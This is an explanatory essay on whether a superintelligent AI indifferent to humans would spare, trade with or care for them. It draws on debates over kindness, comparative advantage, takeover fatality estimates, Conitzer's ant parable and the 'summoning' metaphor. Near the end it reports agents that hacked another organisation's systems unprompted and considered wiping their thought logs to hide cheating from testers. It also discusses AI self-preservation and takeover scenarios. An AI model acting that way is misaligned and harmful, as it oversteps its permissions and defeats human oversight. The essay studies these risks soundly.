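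Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents that an AI would not share, such as early humans' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another. *Niceness is unnatural* adds that people can often tell who really cares about them, which makes it useful to care. Christiano countered that if many separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, other minds would probably have had accidents that made them kinder too. He did find one argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors weren't smart enough to see when it didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. But he thought this would remove kindness only if being kind were a real handicap in training.

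In his original post, Soares said that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people was almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. A LessWrong comment objects to Christiano's side on the grounds that caring slightly about people does not guarantee them a slight share of the resources. Suppose an AI values a unit of energy used for people a thousandth as much as the same unit used for paperclips. It gives people some weight, but it will use every unit for paperclips.

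The reply to that comment was that many human preferences don't work like this. Even people who care mostly about the total amount of good in the universe probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. An AI might also count killing as bad in itself. A reader of Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) gave the example of an AI that loses one point for each person it kills, gains 1,000 points from a star it uses itself, and gains only ten from a star it gives to people. Such an AI would never give people a star, but it would give up almost eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, because killing them would lose it eight billion points. The reader thought an AI was unlikely to have such preferences, but they show that an AI could care little about benefiting people and still care enough not to kill them.

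### Help that people would not want

Soares also objected that an AI might care about people in a way that did them no good. He imagined one that spends a trillionth of its resources granting people's wishes, so that only the most careful wishers end up alive and well. He also asked what an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would do about the baby growing up. He thought humans would have the same trouble with a young alien civilisation. They would probably not just give the aliens what they wanted, because they would be tempted to teach them the meaning of friendship.

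*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about conservation. Even people who love nature might remove mosquitoes that kill children, or parasites that eat their hosts alive, if they could. Likewise, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them in some ways. It might also count nearly all animals equally as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms because there are so many of them. The supplement uses these examples to illustrate how many forms an AI's concern could take, but it mainly predicts that AIs won't develop such concern at all.

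Christiano thought this made ordinary kindness sound much harder than it is, because most people who find that a creature hates their attempts to help it try something else. They don't need a complete theory of its interests to notice that it would rather not die. Soares answered that the danger was more gradual, because people might agree to each of a series of changes and end up as something they would never have chosen. But the exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an unaligned AI would warp existing people instead of killing them. He thought that Christiano's argument might support a chance of at least one in 1,000.

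Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that an AI would stay kind after a great deal of thought. Modern people may find ancient gods interesting, he argued, but they no longer make sacrifices to them, because they don't think the gods are real. An AI might similarly conclude that "existing weak creatures" was a confused category and stop giving it special treatment. Christiano replied that he didn't expect humans to lose 99 per cent of their kindness by thinking for longer, and that most people would be sceptical of anyone who said this would happen.

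Christiano is more convincing on how people help animals that can communicate what they want, as people could with an AI. Soares's objection is stronger over long periods, as the history of dogs suggests. Neither can say how likely an AI is to have the right sort of concern, because human minds are the only ones they can study closely.

### Sparing people without sparing the Earth

An AI could keep people alive with far fewer resources than it would need to keep the Earth as it is. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. The Sun puts out roughly 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so people need about two parts in a quadrillion of its output. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be less than a tenth of a cent. Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the Solar System hardly matters, since an AI that cared about people could support them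 on a fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But an AI that cared only slightly might keep people alive in whatever way used the fewest resources.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes, estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping people in shelters while it boiled the oceans would take even less. Scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers might take only about a trillionth, but Greenblatt counts this as death for anyone who would object to it on reflection.

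He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that AIs that took over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because they cared or because somebody else would reward them for it. He puts the chance that this motivation would not be enough at about 20 per cent. The AIs might be too impatient to wait a month, or be in an industrial race in which none of them could risk slowing down. Or they might never get round to keeping people alive, much as people neglect things they care about only slightly. Together, these estimates give a chance of about 70 per cent that a small motivation exists and is enough to stop people dying as a by-product of industrial growth.

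However, people could also die in the takeover itself, or because an AI had a reason to kill them. Christiano thought both were more likely than death from pure indifference. Counting every cause, Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because he thinks people would fight back rather than let industry kill them as a side effect. Greenblatt acknowledges that his numbers are guesses, but they show that someone can reject near-certain extinction and still think a takeover would be a catastrophe.

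### Dogs and mothers

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, was more cheerful about living under a stronger party. He told Omni magazine in 1987 that he could imagine a time when people would be to robots what dogs are to humans, and that he was rooting for the machines.

Many dogs have comfortable lives, but people have spent thousands of years breeding them from wolves to be useful, friendly or nice to look at. Some of the traits they bred harm the dogs, such as the flat faces that make it hard for pugs to breathe. People also exterminated wolves across large parts of Europe and North America. If robots treated people as people have treated dogs and wolves, they might look after the people they had altered to suit themselves and get rid of the rest. Soares fears a similar outcome, in which an AI likes people enough to keep them but not as they are.

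Commenters on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* disagreed about how bad life as a pet would be, even with a kind owner. One thought being a happy pet was better than being dead, and observed that many people already live good lives without supporting themselves. Another replied that pets have no say in the course of their own lives. A third suggested that a dog also can't own property in any useful sense, because it could never tell whether someone was cheating it.

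Geoffrey Hinton proposed building maternal instincts into AI, based on a relationship in which the weaker party has more influence. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his speech at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025. Hinton said that any smart AI would soon acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so people should not plan on dominating it. The only model he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said (Fortune, 2025). A few months earlier he had put people in the parent's place, comparing AI to a cute tiger cub that might want to kill you when it grew up.

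Hinton also thought the arrangement might last, because most AIs with a maternal instinct wouldn't want people to die and so wouldn't want to get rid of the instinct. This agrees with Bostrom's view that a planning agent has reason to keep its final goals. The instinct would then be stable once an AI had it, but somebody would still have to build it in. According to Entrepreneur, Hinton said he didn't know how to do that technically, though he thought it vital for researchers to work on it.

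A baby also has limited control over its mother. Its crying gets her out of bed, but she decides what it eats and where it sleeps, and constantly overrules it for its own good. This is tolerable because the baby will grow up, whereas people might depend on a superintelligence in this way for ever. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and argued for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. But if Hinton is right that people won't be able to control a superintelligence, they may have to accept less agency than Li wants.

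The mother comparison also relies on an unusually strong form of care, which evolution produced for a mother's own young. It doesn't show that a stronger party will care about a weaker one without such a tie. Hinton's argument doesn't depend on that, because he proposes that engineers build the tie deliberately. Yudkowsky was impatient with people who assume that superintelligences will love us like parents even if nobody builds them to.

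### Octopuses and grizzly bears

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that creating something like a second advanced species is frightening, but regrets that talk of AIs as tools and competitors leaves so little room for curiosity and respect. His model is the filmmaker Craig Foster, who dived in a South African kelp forest every day until a wary octopus reached out to touch his hand. Carlsmith suggests that an AI might be a "fellow-creature" too, even before anyone knows whether it is conscious.

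Foster had little to fear from an octopus. Carlsmith's other example is Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. He filmed and petted them, and refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence round his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate Treadwell and his girlfriend. Werner Herzog, who made a documentary from the footage, said he saw no kinship or mercy in the bears' faces, only "the overwhelming indifference of nature". Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to look for a fellow creature in the bears, but wrong to treat them like people in bear costumes.

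He expects AIs to be harder to read than bears, because developers train them to seem human and they may have reasons to seem more human than they are. They may be funny, gracious and perceptive about the people they talk to. Unlike Herzog's bears, which gave Treadwell a blank stare, an indifferent AI might be very polite for as long as it needed people.

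## Whether people could talk to and trade with a far more capable AI

An AI that didn't care about people might still pay them for things it needed, as a traveller pays a taxi driver whose welfare he doesn't care about. People who hope to trade with a superintelligence often hear the reply "We don't trade with ants," meaning that a much weaker party has nothing worth buying, or nothing that the stronger party couldn't simply take.

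### Ants for hire

Grace (2023) thought this reply was wrong about ants. She wrote that ants could do a lot of work that people would gladly pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes or carrying glue to a crack that nobody can reach. People can't get this work by force. If they attack the ants, they gain only some dirt and a few crumbs.

She estimated the ants' daily wages. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs about $3 if the ants accept sugar. She raised this to $5 a day because the ants might want more than they could get by foraging. In return, they could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. By her estimate, a colony of meat ants that takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot moves about 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor. Light cleaning by a person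 costs around $35 an hour in the United States, so $5 pays for less than nine minutes of it. The ants would have a bigger advantage on the outside of a skyscraper, because people find floors fairly easy to clean.

According to Grace, people don't hire ants because they can't tell them what needs doing or that they would get sugar in return. She allowed that ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. But even a very crude deal, such as every ant leaving the house at once in return for a plate of honey in the garden, would benefit both sides. AI systems can already talk to people, so the main obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't exist between people and AI. She didn't think it would matter much if an AI had concepts that no human could grasp, because an offer like "go over there and we won't kill you" requires very few of them.

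Being able to communicate doesn't always lead to trade, though. Dogs can learn to do tricks for biscuits, but people own them and breed the more willing ones rather than negotiate with them. An AI that could talk to people might also prefer to give them orders, or to build something more obliging. If it offered them a bargain such as "go over there and we won't kill you", it would be coercing them, as a mugger does.

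Grace conceded that ants can do many things humans can't, whereas an AI may eventually be able to do everything humans can. People would then be less useful to it than ants would be to us if we could talk to them. She wondered whether AI would want to trade with ants for longer than with us, since it would probably be better than we are at working out how to talk to them. But an AI might become very powerful well before it could do every human job, and she expected people to remain useful in some niches in the meantime.

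### Parts and repairs

People could be worse than an AI at everything and still have something to sell. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in the early nineteenth century. Suppose an AI and a person can each spend an hour making machine parts or doing repairs:

| | Parts per hour | Repairs per hour | What one repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 parts |
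| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 part |

The AI is a thousand times better than the person at making parts and a hundred times better at repairs. In the time each takes to do a repair, the AI could make 10 parts and the person could make only one. Suppose they agree to trade 5 parts for a repair. The person gets 5 parts instead of 1, and the AI gives up 5 parts instead of 10. Both are better off, even if the AI doesn't care about the person at all.

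Now suppose that the AI could make 20 parts an hour with the land and energy that the person lives on. Trading with the person gains it 5 parts an hour, so it would gain 15 more by taking the land and giving up the trade. The person could lower their price, but below 1 part they would do better making parts for themselves, and even at 1 part the AI would gain only 9. If it forced the person to do repairs for nothing, it would gain 10, still less than the 20 from taking the land. No deal over repairs can therefore save the person. The principle of comparative advantage still holds: trading is better for both sides than leaving each other alone, but the stronger side can sometimes gain more by taking what the weaker one has.

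Yudkowsky made the same point with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which produce hot dogs and buns. Freedonia is better at making both, but trade still cuts the labour it needs from 26 hours to 25, and cuts Sylvania's from 50 to 45. He noted that this result depends on the assumption that everyone's labour will continue to exist.

Ricardo's model protects the weaker party by assuming that its property is secure, including its ownership of itself. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains this by considering what happens to a party that refuses to trade. In the model, a country that turns down a deal goes back to making its own cloth and wine, but a party that refuses a conqueror may be killed.

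If the person's property is secure, the AI can't take the land and has to rent it. The person could charge almost the full 20 parts an hour, nearly four times what they earned from repairs. They might rent out most of the land and live on the rest.

But someone who rents their land could lose it without anybody breaking the law. The AI could pay the landlord up to 20 parts an hour, while the tenant can't earn more than 10 from repairs. Noah Smith, the owner of the rabbit, has argued that comparative advantage could keep people in well-paid jobs even if AI became better at every conceivable task. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to him, quotes his caveat that the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes a related objection to Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and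 built a website to demonstrate the principle. It argues that comparative advantage can show which jobs people should do, but doesn't guarantee that the pay will keep them alive. Krier agreed that people would need other protections too.

The example also assumes that the AI's time is scarce. The AI gives up 10 parts to do a repair because it could have spent the time making parts. If it could run an extra copy of itself for 50 parts an hour, and that copy did 100 repairs in that hour, each repair would take only half a part. The person couldn't offer repairs for so little. Yudkowsky compared the hope of buying sunlight from a superintelligence to the hope of selling Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault might enjoy the Oreo that much, but he can get one for less elsewhere. An AI that could copy itself using few resources would keep doing so until it ran short of something else, probably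 energy or materials, which people also need.

### Horses and treaties

The two sides also argue from history, above all from what happened to horses. *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, by the historian Matthew Lowenstein, uses horses as a stand-in for humans under AI. For most of the nearly 6,000 years in which people have kept horses, better technology meant more work for the animals. When the railways came, people needed more horses than ever to haul freight to and from the stations, though some had predicted that horses would disappear. The turning point came only around 1920, as motor vehicles took over short journeys and farm machines took over the fields. The United States had more than 25 million horses, ponies and donkeys in 1920, and about 3 million by 1970. People were still fond of horses, but they stopped growing feed for so many.

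The history of horses is a warning to anyone who feels safe because new machines have always created new jobs. For a century, new machines created work for horses too, before machines replaced them. It is less clear that this shows a failure of trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses never chose to trade with their owners and could not opt out, so Ricardo's argument about comparative advantage never applied to them.

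The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, adds that horses basically had one job, whereas people buy a vast range of things from one another. For demand for human labour to vanish, every product would have to lose all the human work in its supply chain, including the cleaning of the factory. Suppose AI took over 85 per cent of the economy, and the remaining 15 per cent of spending went on services such as care for the old and live performance, with labour making up at least 30 per cent of their value. Labour would still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent, of all spending, and the economy might be far larger than it is now. This is a good answer to people who expect wages to fall to zero while humans still hold the money, but it doesn't help if indifferent AIs hold nearly all of it, because they would have no reason to buy these services.

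The other case is the European settlement of North America, which Yudkowsky cites as one where the stronger side didn't find it most profitable to trade and leave the weaker side its land. "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on," he wrote of the Native Americans. But a 1994 paper by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, summarised in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, found that treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830. After that, the two sides increasingly settled disputes by war.

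Anderson and McChesney explained the change by the relative costs of fighting and bargaining. In The American Conservative's summary, violence became more likely when fighting became cheaper, for instance because one side had better weapons. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* also points to the standing army that the United States set up during its war with Mexico in the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted a tribe's land usually had to do the fighting themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had more reason to look for a peaceful solution.

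This history counts against the view that a stronger party never bargains, but it is not very reassuring. Settlers and tribes could talk to each other throughout, and many of the treaties themselves handed over land. The settlers had held back because of the losses they would suffer in fighting, and those losses fell. In the example of the parts and repairs, suppose that the AI would use up 15,000 parts in seizing the land. It would then gain an extra 15 parts an hour, so it would recover the 15,000 in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

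### A ruler who needs taxpayers

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare might not take everything. In his example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips needs zinc, which people own. If a government can punish theft severely enough and finds it worthwhile to do so, the AI buys the zinc.

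Thompson then takes away people's advantages one at a time. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals of equal strength, people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The AI therefore takes only part of what they make, so that they stay. He calls this a "market for theft". If there are no rivals, a patient AI still has reason to tax people instead of robbing them, because people who have lost everything produce less the following year.

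Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year if it steals everything, *s* what it gets in each later year, and *T* what it gets every year from taxing. Let *δ* be the value it puts on a tonne of zinc next year compared with a tonne now. Taxing is better for the AI if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose stealing yields 100 tonnes in the first year and 10 a year after that, while taxing yields 40 tonnes every year. An AI that values next year's zinc at 90 per cent of this year's would value taxing at 400 tonnes in total and stealing at 190. It would prefer to steal only if it valued next year's zinc at less than two-thirds of this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed designing AIs to care only about the short term as a safety measure, but he thinks this could backfire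 because impatience favours stealing.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson borrowed this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's research on how people in west central Africa dealt with bandits in the late precolonial period. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

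This argument depends on the AI needing people to produce the zinc. Suppose that after seizing the mines it could run them itself and get 50 tonnes a year. Stealing would then be worth 550 tonnes to the AI that values next year's zinc at 90 per cent of this year's, compared with 400 for taxing, and a more patient AI would find stealing even more attractive. Thompson replies in a footnote that the AI would leave the mining to people because it would have better things to do, such as designing nanomachines. This is the comparative advantage argument again, and it fails if the AI can make more copies of itself with few resources or has a better use for the land.

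He briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal, but it might still do great damage as a side effect, and he suggests people could bribe it to stop. He doesn't say what they would offer, and it is hard to see what a self-sufficient AI would accept.

Stock is confident that AI needs people. He imagines a fairly dim AI that considers wiping out humanity but decides to use it instead. Because war would be a nuisance, the AI persuades people that building power stations and chip factories is their own idea, and that the machines serve them. The scenario is meant to sound absurd, but Stock points out that people are already doing this. He writes, "We're the best servants anyone could dream of!" and adds that people are also cheap to use.

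He is right that AI companies employ a great many people to supply their systems with chips and electricity. But people who serve an AI while believing they control it won't ask it for wages, so their usefulness gives them little bargaining power. The arrangement could also make them dependent on the AI. In his extermination scenario, the AI waits a century, and by then it runs their transport, commerce and power grids, so it can exterminate them just by switching itself off. People would no longer have Ricardo's alternative of going back to making their own cloth and wine.

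Another proposal is to give AIs a stake in the laws that protect people. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs should have the right to earn wages, make contracts, and own things such as land and shares. He contrasts this with a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein in which AIs still want to employ humans, for instance to maintain data centres. AIs with savings could lose them if property law broke down, so they might have reason to uphold it even if human work was worth nothing to them. Property rights for AIs are more promising where there are many AIs that can rob one another. A single AI that could guard its own possessions would not need the law, and it might also find a way to take people's property while respecting everyone else's.

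### Seven ways to serve ants

Trade is one way of living beside an AI that doesn't care about people. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, doubts that the difficulties would disappear if the AI did exactly what people wanted. He supposes that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and presents seven imaginary memoirs by those humans, each standing for a way of aligning a superintelligent AI with people. He asks whether the humans would do what the ants wanted, as the ants understood it, rather than whether they would make good guardians by human standards.

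In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ant colony and rush to spear any anteater that comes near. They are like an AI that helps only with immediate tasks. The humans never study disease, so when ants start dying in large numbers, the humans carry on with their work.

The humans in the second memoir have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the ant colonies to spear them, but sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. The story illustrates what can happen when an AI maximises a reward that only roughly matches what its makers want. In most such stories, including the one about the paperclip maximiser, readers can see the mistake at once, but Conitzer's ants could not have foreseen the farms, and no one could explain the farms to them afterwards.

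The next three memoirs restrict the humans to prevent such surprises. In the third, the humans may study whatever they like in their spare time, but they do only the same kinds of things for the ants as before. An AI might behave like this if its makers trained it to copy demonstrations, or forbade it to act on theories they couldn't follow. The humans identify the fungus that is killing the ants, but the ants still die. In the fourth, the humans may only give information, as in the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" that answers questions and takes no action. They tell the ants where to find food, but can't explain infection to them. In the fifth, the humans may act on what they know, as long as the ants would recognise each action. They lead infected ants away from the nest, but they can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

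In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except change what the ants hold sacred. Human laboratories cover Mars, where researchers are learning to deal with meteorites and volcanoes and to move the Earth to safety as the Sun ages. The ants are well protected, but they can't leave the Earth because nobody may alter an anthill. Perhaps they would have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different anthills, but this arrangement doesn't allow it. It also puts countless humans to work for a single species on one planet.

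In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. The Council resembles an AI that is unsure what people want and tries to learn it from their behaviour. The narrator is a lowly engineer helping to send some ants away at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop more quickly. The Council thought the ants would probably like that, though not all its members agreed. Conitzer isn't sure that the question has an answer, because ants that could understand the choice would be very different from real ants. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what was good for them.

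None of these humans disregards the ants. In the terms of the drilling example, *w* can be as large as you like. The difficulty is with *H*, how things go for the other party, because the ants can't say what would count as going well in situations they can't imagine. The chapter raises a problem that would remain even if nobody built an indifferent AI.

Some of the failures are worse than others. Conitzer says the ants would rather have no humans than humans who run anteater farms. But where disease destroys the colonies, it might well have done so without humans, and in the sixth memoir the ants are probably safer than any species has ever been. He accepts that some people might settle for an outcome like that. His examples therefore make a stronger case that people would miss out on much of what a superintelligence could do for them than that they would come to harm.

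He assumes that each kind of alignment is technically possible, and sets aside the idea that people might merge with machines. He grants that real ants could never have caused any of this, and that he may have overlooked an approach that would work. He thinks the memoirs should still make readers more pessimistic about controlling a true superintelligence.

Conitzer concludes that the methods researchers can test today are the least likely to work on an AI as far above people as people are above ants. He suspects that many researchers have a more modest system in mind, such as one that outdoes people in speed or engineering without understanding the world much better. Such a system could still be very dangerous, so he thinks their work is worth doing. Aligning a true superintelligence really well might require solving every problem in philosophy, including whether there are moral facts for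 it to discover. He compares this to the hardest problems in computer science, which people often solve well enough for practical purposes.

The comparison may make people look more helpless than they are. A patient who knows nothing about drugs can still tell her doctor that she wants to live and let him choose the treatment. If the ants could have given an instruction that general, the humans in the fifth memoir could have used the antifungal. But general permission also made the anteater farms possible. Patients can give it fairly safely because other doctors can check their doctor's work, whereas perhaps only another AI could check a superintelligence's.

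### Bargains and instructions

Grace says that two parties need few concepts in common to make a deal, while Conitzer says that people may have too few to direct a superintelligence well. Both can be right. A person who repairs a machine for an AI in exchange for 5 parts has to know what a repair is and be able to count the parts, but doesn't need to know what the AI will do with the machine. Someone who asks an AI to look after humanity leaves it to choose among options that nobody has thought of, so they can't tell it in advance which ones would be acceptable.

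But the bargain people would most want from a superintelligence is a promise not to harm them, which is much more like an instruction than a sale. Suppose the ants agree to leave the house in return for their lives. The householder keeps his word, but a year later he drains the garden pond and their new nest dries out. The ants could have asked him not to drain the pond only if they had known that people can drain ponds. A treaty with a superintelligence would have to cover whatever it might do to the air, the climate or people's minds, including things no human negotiator had imagined.

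A promise of safety is also hard to enforce. People have the most to offer while an AI still needs them, but they need the protection later, when it no longer does. Thompson's solution was to have the AI deliver its side of the trade first, so that nobody has to trust it. This works for goods, but not for a promise to leave people alone for the next hundred years, which the AI can only keep over time.

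## AI development described as summoning

In stories about magic, people bargain with beings far more powerful than themselves. The magician draws a circle, and the demon must obey him as long as the circle holds. Several prominent people have described AI development as summoning a powerful being that its summoners did not design and may not be able to control.

### From the pentagram to the portal

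The best-known version is Musk's. At an MIT symposium in October 2014, he said, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," as TIME reported. He mentioned the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and said it "didn't work out." He also called for international regulation of AI. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 and started another AI company, xAI, in 2023. The remark was still well known in July 2026, when *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented it as TechRadar's quote of the day.

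New York Times columnist Ross Douthat placed the idea in a longer history in "The Return of the Magicians", published on 5 March 2023. He compared the excitement about AI with that about UFOs and the hallucinogenic drug DMT. In all three he saw a wish to find or invent a nonhuman mind that could help people do what they can't do alone. The sociologist Livingston (2023), in *New Technologies, Old Attitudes*, quotes his older examples, in which people hope to "bind a djinn, create a golem or manipulate a god or fairy". Livingston found the column optimistic and was surprised that Douthat didn't mention how badly such deals turn out, though Douthat did warn that people should fear a summoned being even when it appears to obey.

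A week later Ezra Klein, another Times columnist, took up Douthat's idea in "This Changes Everything". Klein had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and talked to many of the people building AI. McKibben, in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, counts his reporting among the most dedicated on the subject. Klein wrote that the coders thought they might summon demons, and that "They are calling anyway." He described them as casting spells with no idea what would come through the portal, and was struck by how freely they admitted this.

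Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, borrowed Musk's phrase in an interview a few days after AmFest 2025, a conservative conference. "We are summoning the demon in a very primal way," he said in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026). But he was at least as worried about the people building AI, and he saw the main question as whether "tech bros" or the American people would decide the country's direction.

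Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had resigned from Anthropic the week before, used an alien instead of a demon in the analogy on the television programme *This Week* on 13 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). He said that superintelligence had "been likened to summoning an alien species", and that the thought of an alien mind people don't fully understand was terrifying even without a concrete scenario. NDTV's *We Are Summoning An Alien Species* quotes him in English, but its headline is worded as fact, while he was passing on a comparison. In 360.ru's Russian report, *Экс-сотрудник Anthropic и OpenAI Джейкоб Коксон сравнил ИИ с разумом пришельца*, he calls the comparison quite appropriate.

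### The broom that would not stop

The mathematician Norbert Wiener used tales of magic to warn about machines decades before Musk. One of his favourites was Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which he discussed in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). While his master is out, the apprentice casts a spell on a broom to make it fetch water, then finds he has forgotten the word to stop it. He splits the broom with an axe, and both halves fetch water. The house is flooding when the sorcerer comes home and sends the brooms back to their corner.

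Wiener thought magic was dangerous because it is literal and gives you what you ask for, "not what you should have asked for". He cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and get it as compensation when machinery kills their son. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener argued that if people build a machine that acts too fast for them to interfere, they had better be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

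The broom is a better picture of indifference than Musk's demon, because it has no malice toward the apprentice and would fetch water even if he were out of the house. The poem is more comforting than the situation Wiener feared, though, because the old sorcerer knows the word that stops the broom. If a superintelligence got out of control, there might be nobody more capable who could stop it.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener also warned that a machine able to learn, like a genie, would be under no obligation to decide as people would have decided. Unlike the apprentice's broom, which does exactly what it was told, a learning machine might do something nobody had told it to do, which is closer to what Klein and Coxon worry about.

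### How far training resembles a summoning

People who describe AI development as summoning usually imply that developers did not design the AI they bring into being, and that it has its own goals. They also imply that the safeguards are untested and that developers are going ahead anyway. Some of these claims are much truer of real AI systems than others.

To make a large language model, engineers set up a network with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or part of a word. A program measures the error, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over hundreds of billions of words. In later stages, developers reward the model for answers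 that people like or that solve a problem.

The engineers write the training procedure and choose the data, but nobody chooses the individual weights or can tell from looking at them everything the model will do. In that sense the engineers don't design what arrives, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares called a chapter of their 2025 book "Grown, Not Crafted".

Klein exaggerates, however, when he says the coders have "no idea" what is coming. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth as much computing power. Such forecasts work well for a model's average error in predicting text, but less well for particular skills. A demon also exists before anyone summons it, whereas developers create a model, largely from human writing. Unlike a magician summoning a demon, they can save a copy partway through training,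 study it, and go back and train it differently.

The language of spells fits the use of AI systems rather better. In *Is the AI spell-casting metaphor harmful or helpful?*, the software developer Willison (2022) describes having told people that someone who writes prompts for these systems is a wizard, no longer a programmer. He knew that adding the word "Neuromancer" to a prompt worked, but not why. He said that people were collecting such words in a spell book, and that an unlucky combination might bring out demons. But someone who writes prompts is only finding out what an existing model does, and can usually delete a bad result and try again.

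In the radio interview printed as WYSO's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), Coxon described OpenAI agents that hacked into another organisation's systems without being told to, because they thought it might help with their task. He said they also considered wiping the logs of their own thoughts, since they feared they would fail the test if humans saw that they had cheated. People had set the task, so the example is clearer evidence that the agents chose their own means than that they had ends of their own.

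Coxon also thought that a desire not to be turned off would arise quite naturally in an advanced AI. Omohundro's chess robot has such a desire, but only because it can't play chess without power. Training might still give an AI final goals that its makers never intended. Unlike the purposes of a demon, which it already has when it is summoned, those goals would come from the training, and the makers might be able to change them by training the AI differently.

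The magician in Musk's analogy first tests his pentagram when the demon is already in the room. AI companies do test their safeguards, and the agents Coxon described broke out during a test, so the developers learned that a safeguard had failed and could still repair it. Superintelligence is a harder case because developers can't test safeguards on a system more capable than any they have built, and safeguards that contain weaker systems may not contain it. Coxon said that researchers don't yet know how to control such systems safely, or whether they will learn how in time if the companies keep racing.

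### Why the callers carry on

Developers' own statements strongly support the remaining claim, that they know the danger and go ahead. "People essentially are aware" that their work could lead to an AI takeover by the end of the decade if they don't slow down, Coxon said in a clip in ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 9-13-26* (2026). He told the programme's host that the big risks came up in conversation at work about twice a week. Klein often asked developers why they kept going if they thought a calamity was so possible. He reported that many felt a responsibility to bring the new intelligence into the world.

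Coxon explained the companies' reasoning with another fantasy, the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. In this analogy, the ring is superintelligence. A company sees a rival pursuing it and concludes that neither it nor any government can stop the rival, so it had better build superintelligence first and do so safely.

The reasoning can be sound for a careful company, but it leaves out the effect of joining the race. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if a careless company builds superintelligence and 10 per cent if a careful one does. The careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, but the competition makes both companies hurry, which adds 5 percentage points to each risk. The chance of disaster is now the average of 25 and 15 per cent, which is 20 per cent, the same as if the careful company had stayed out. If hurrying added more than 5 points to each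 risk, the careful company would increase the chance of disaster by joining.

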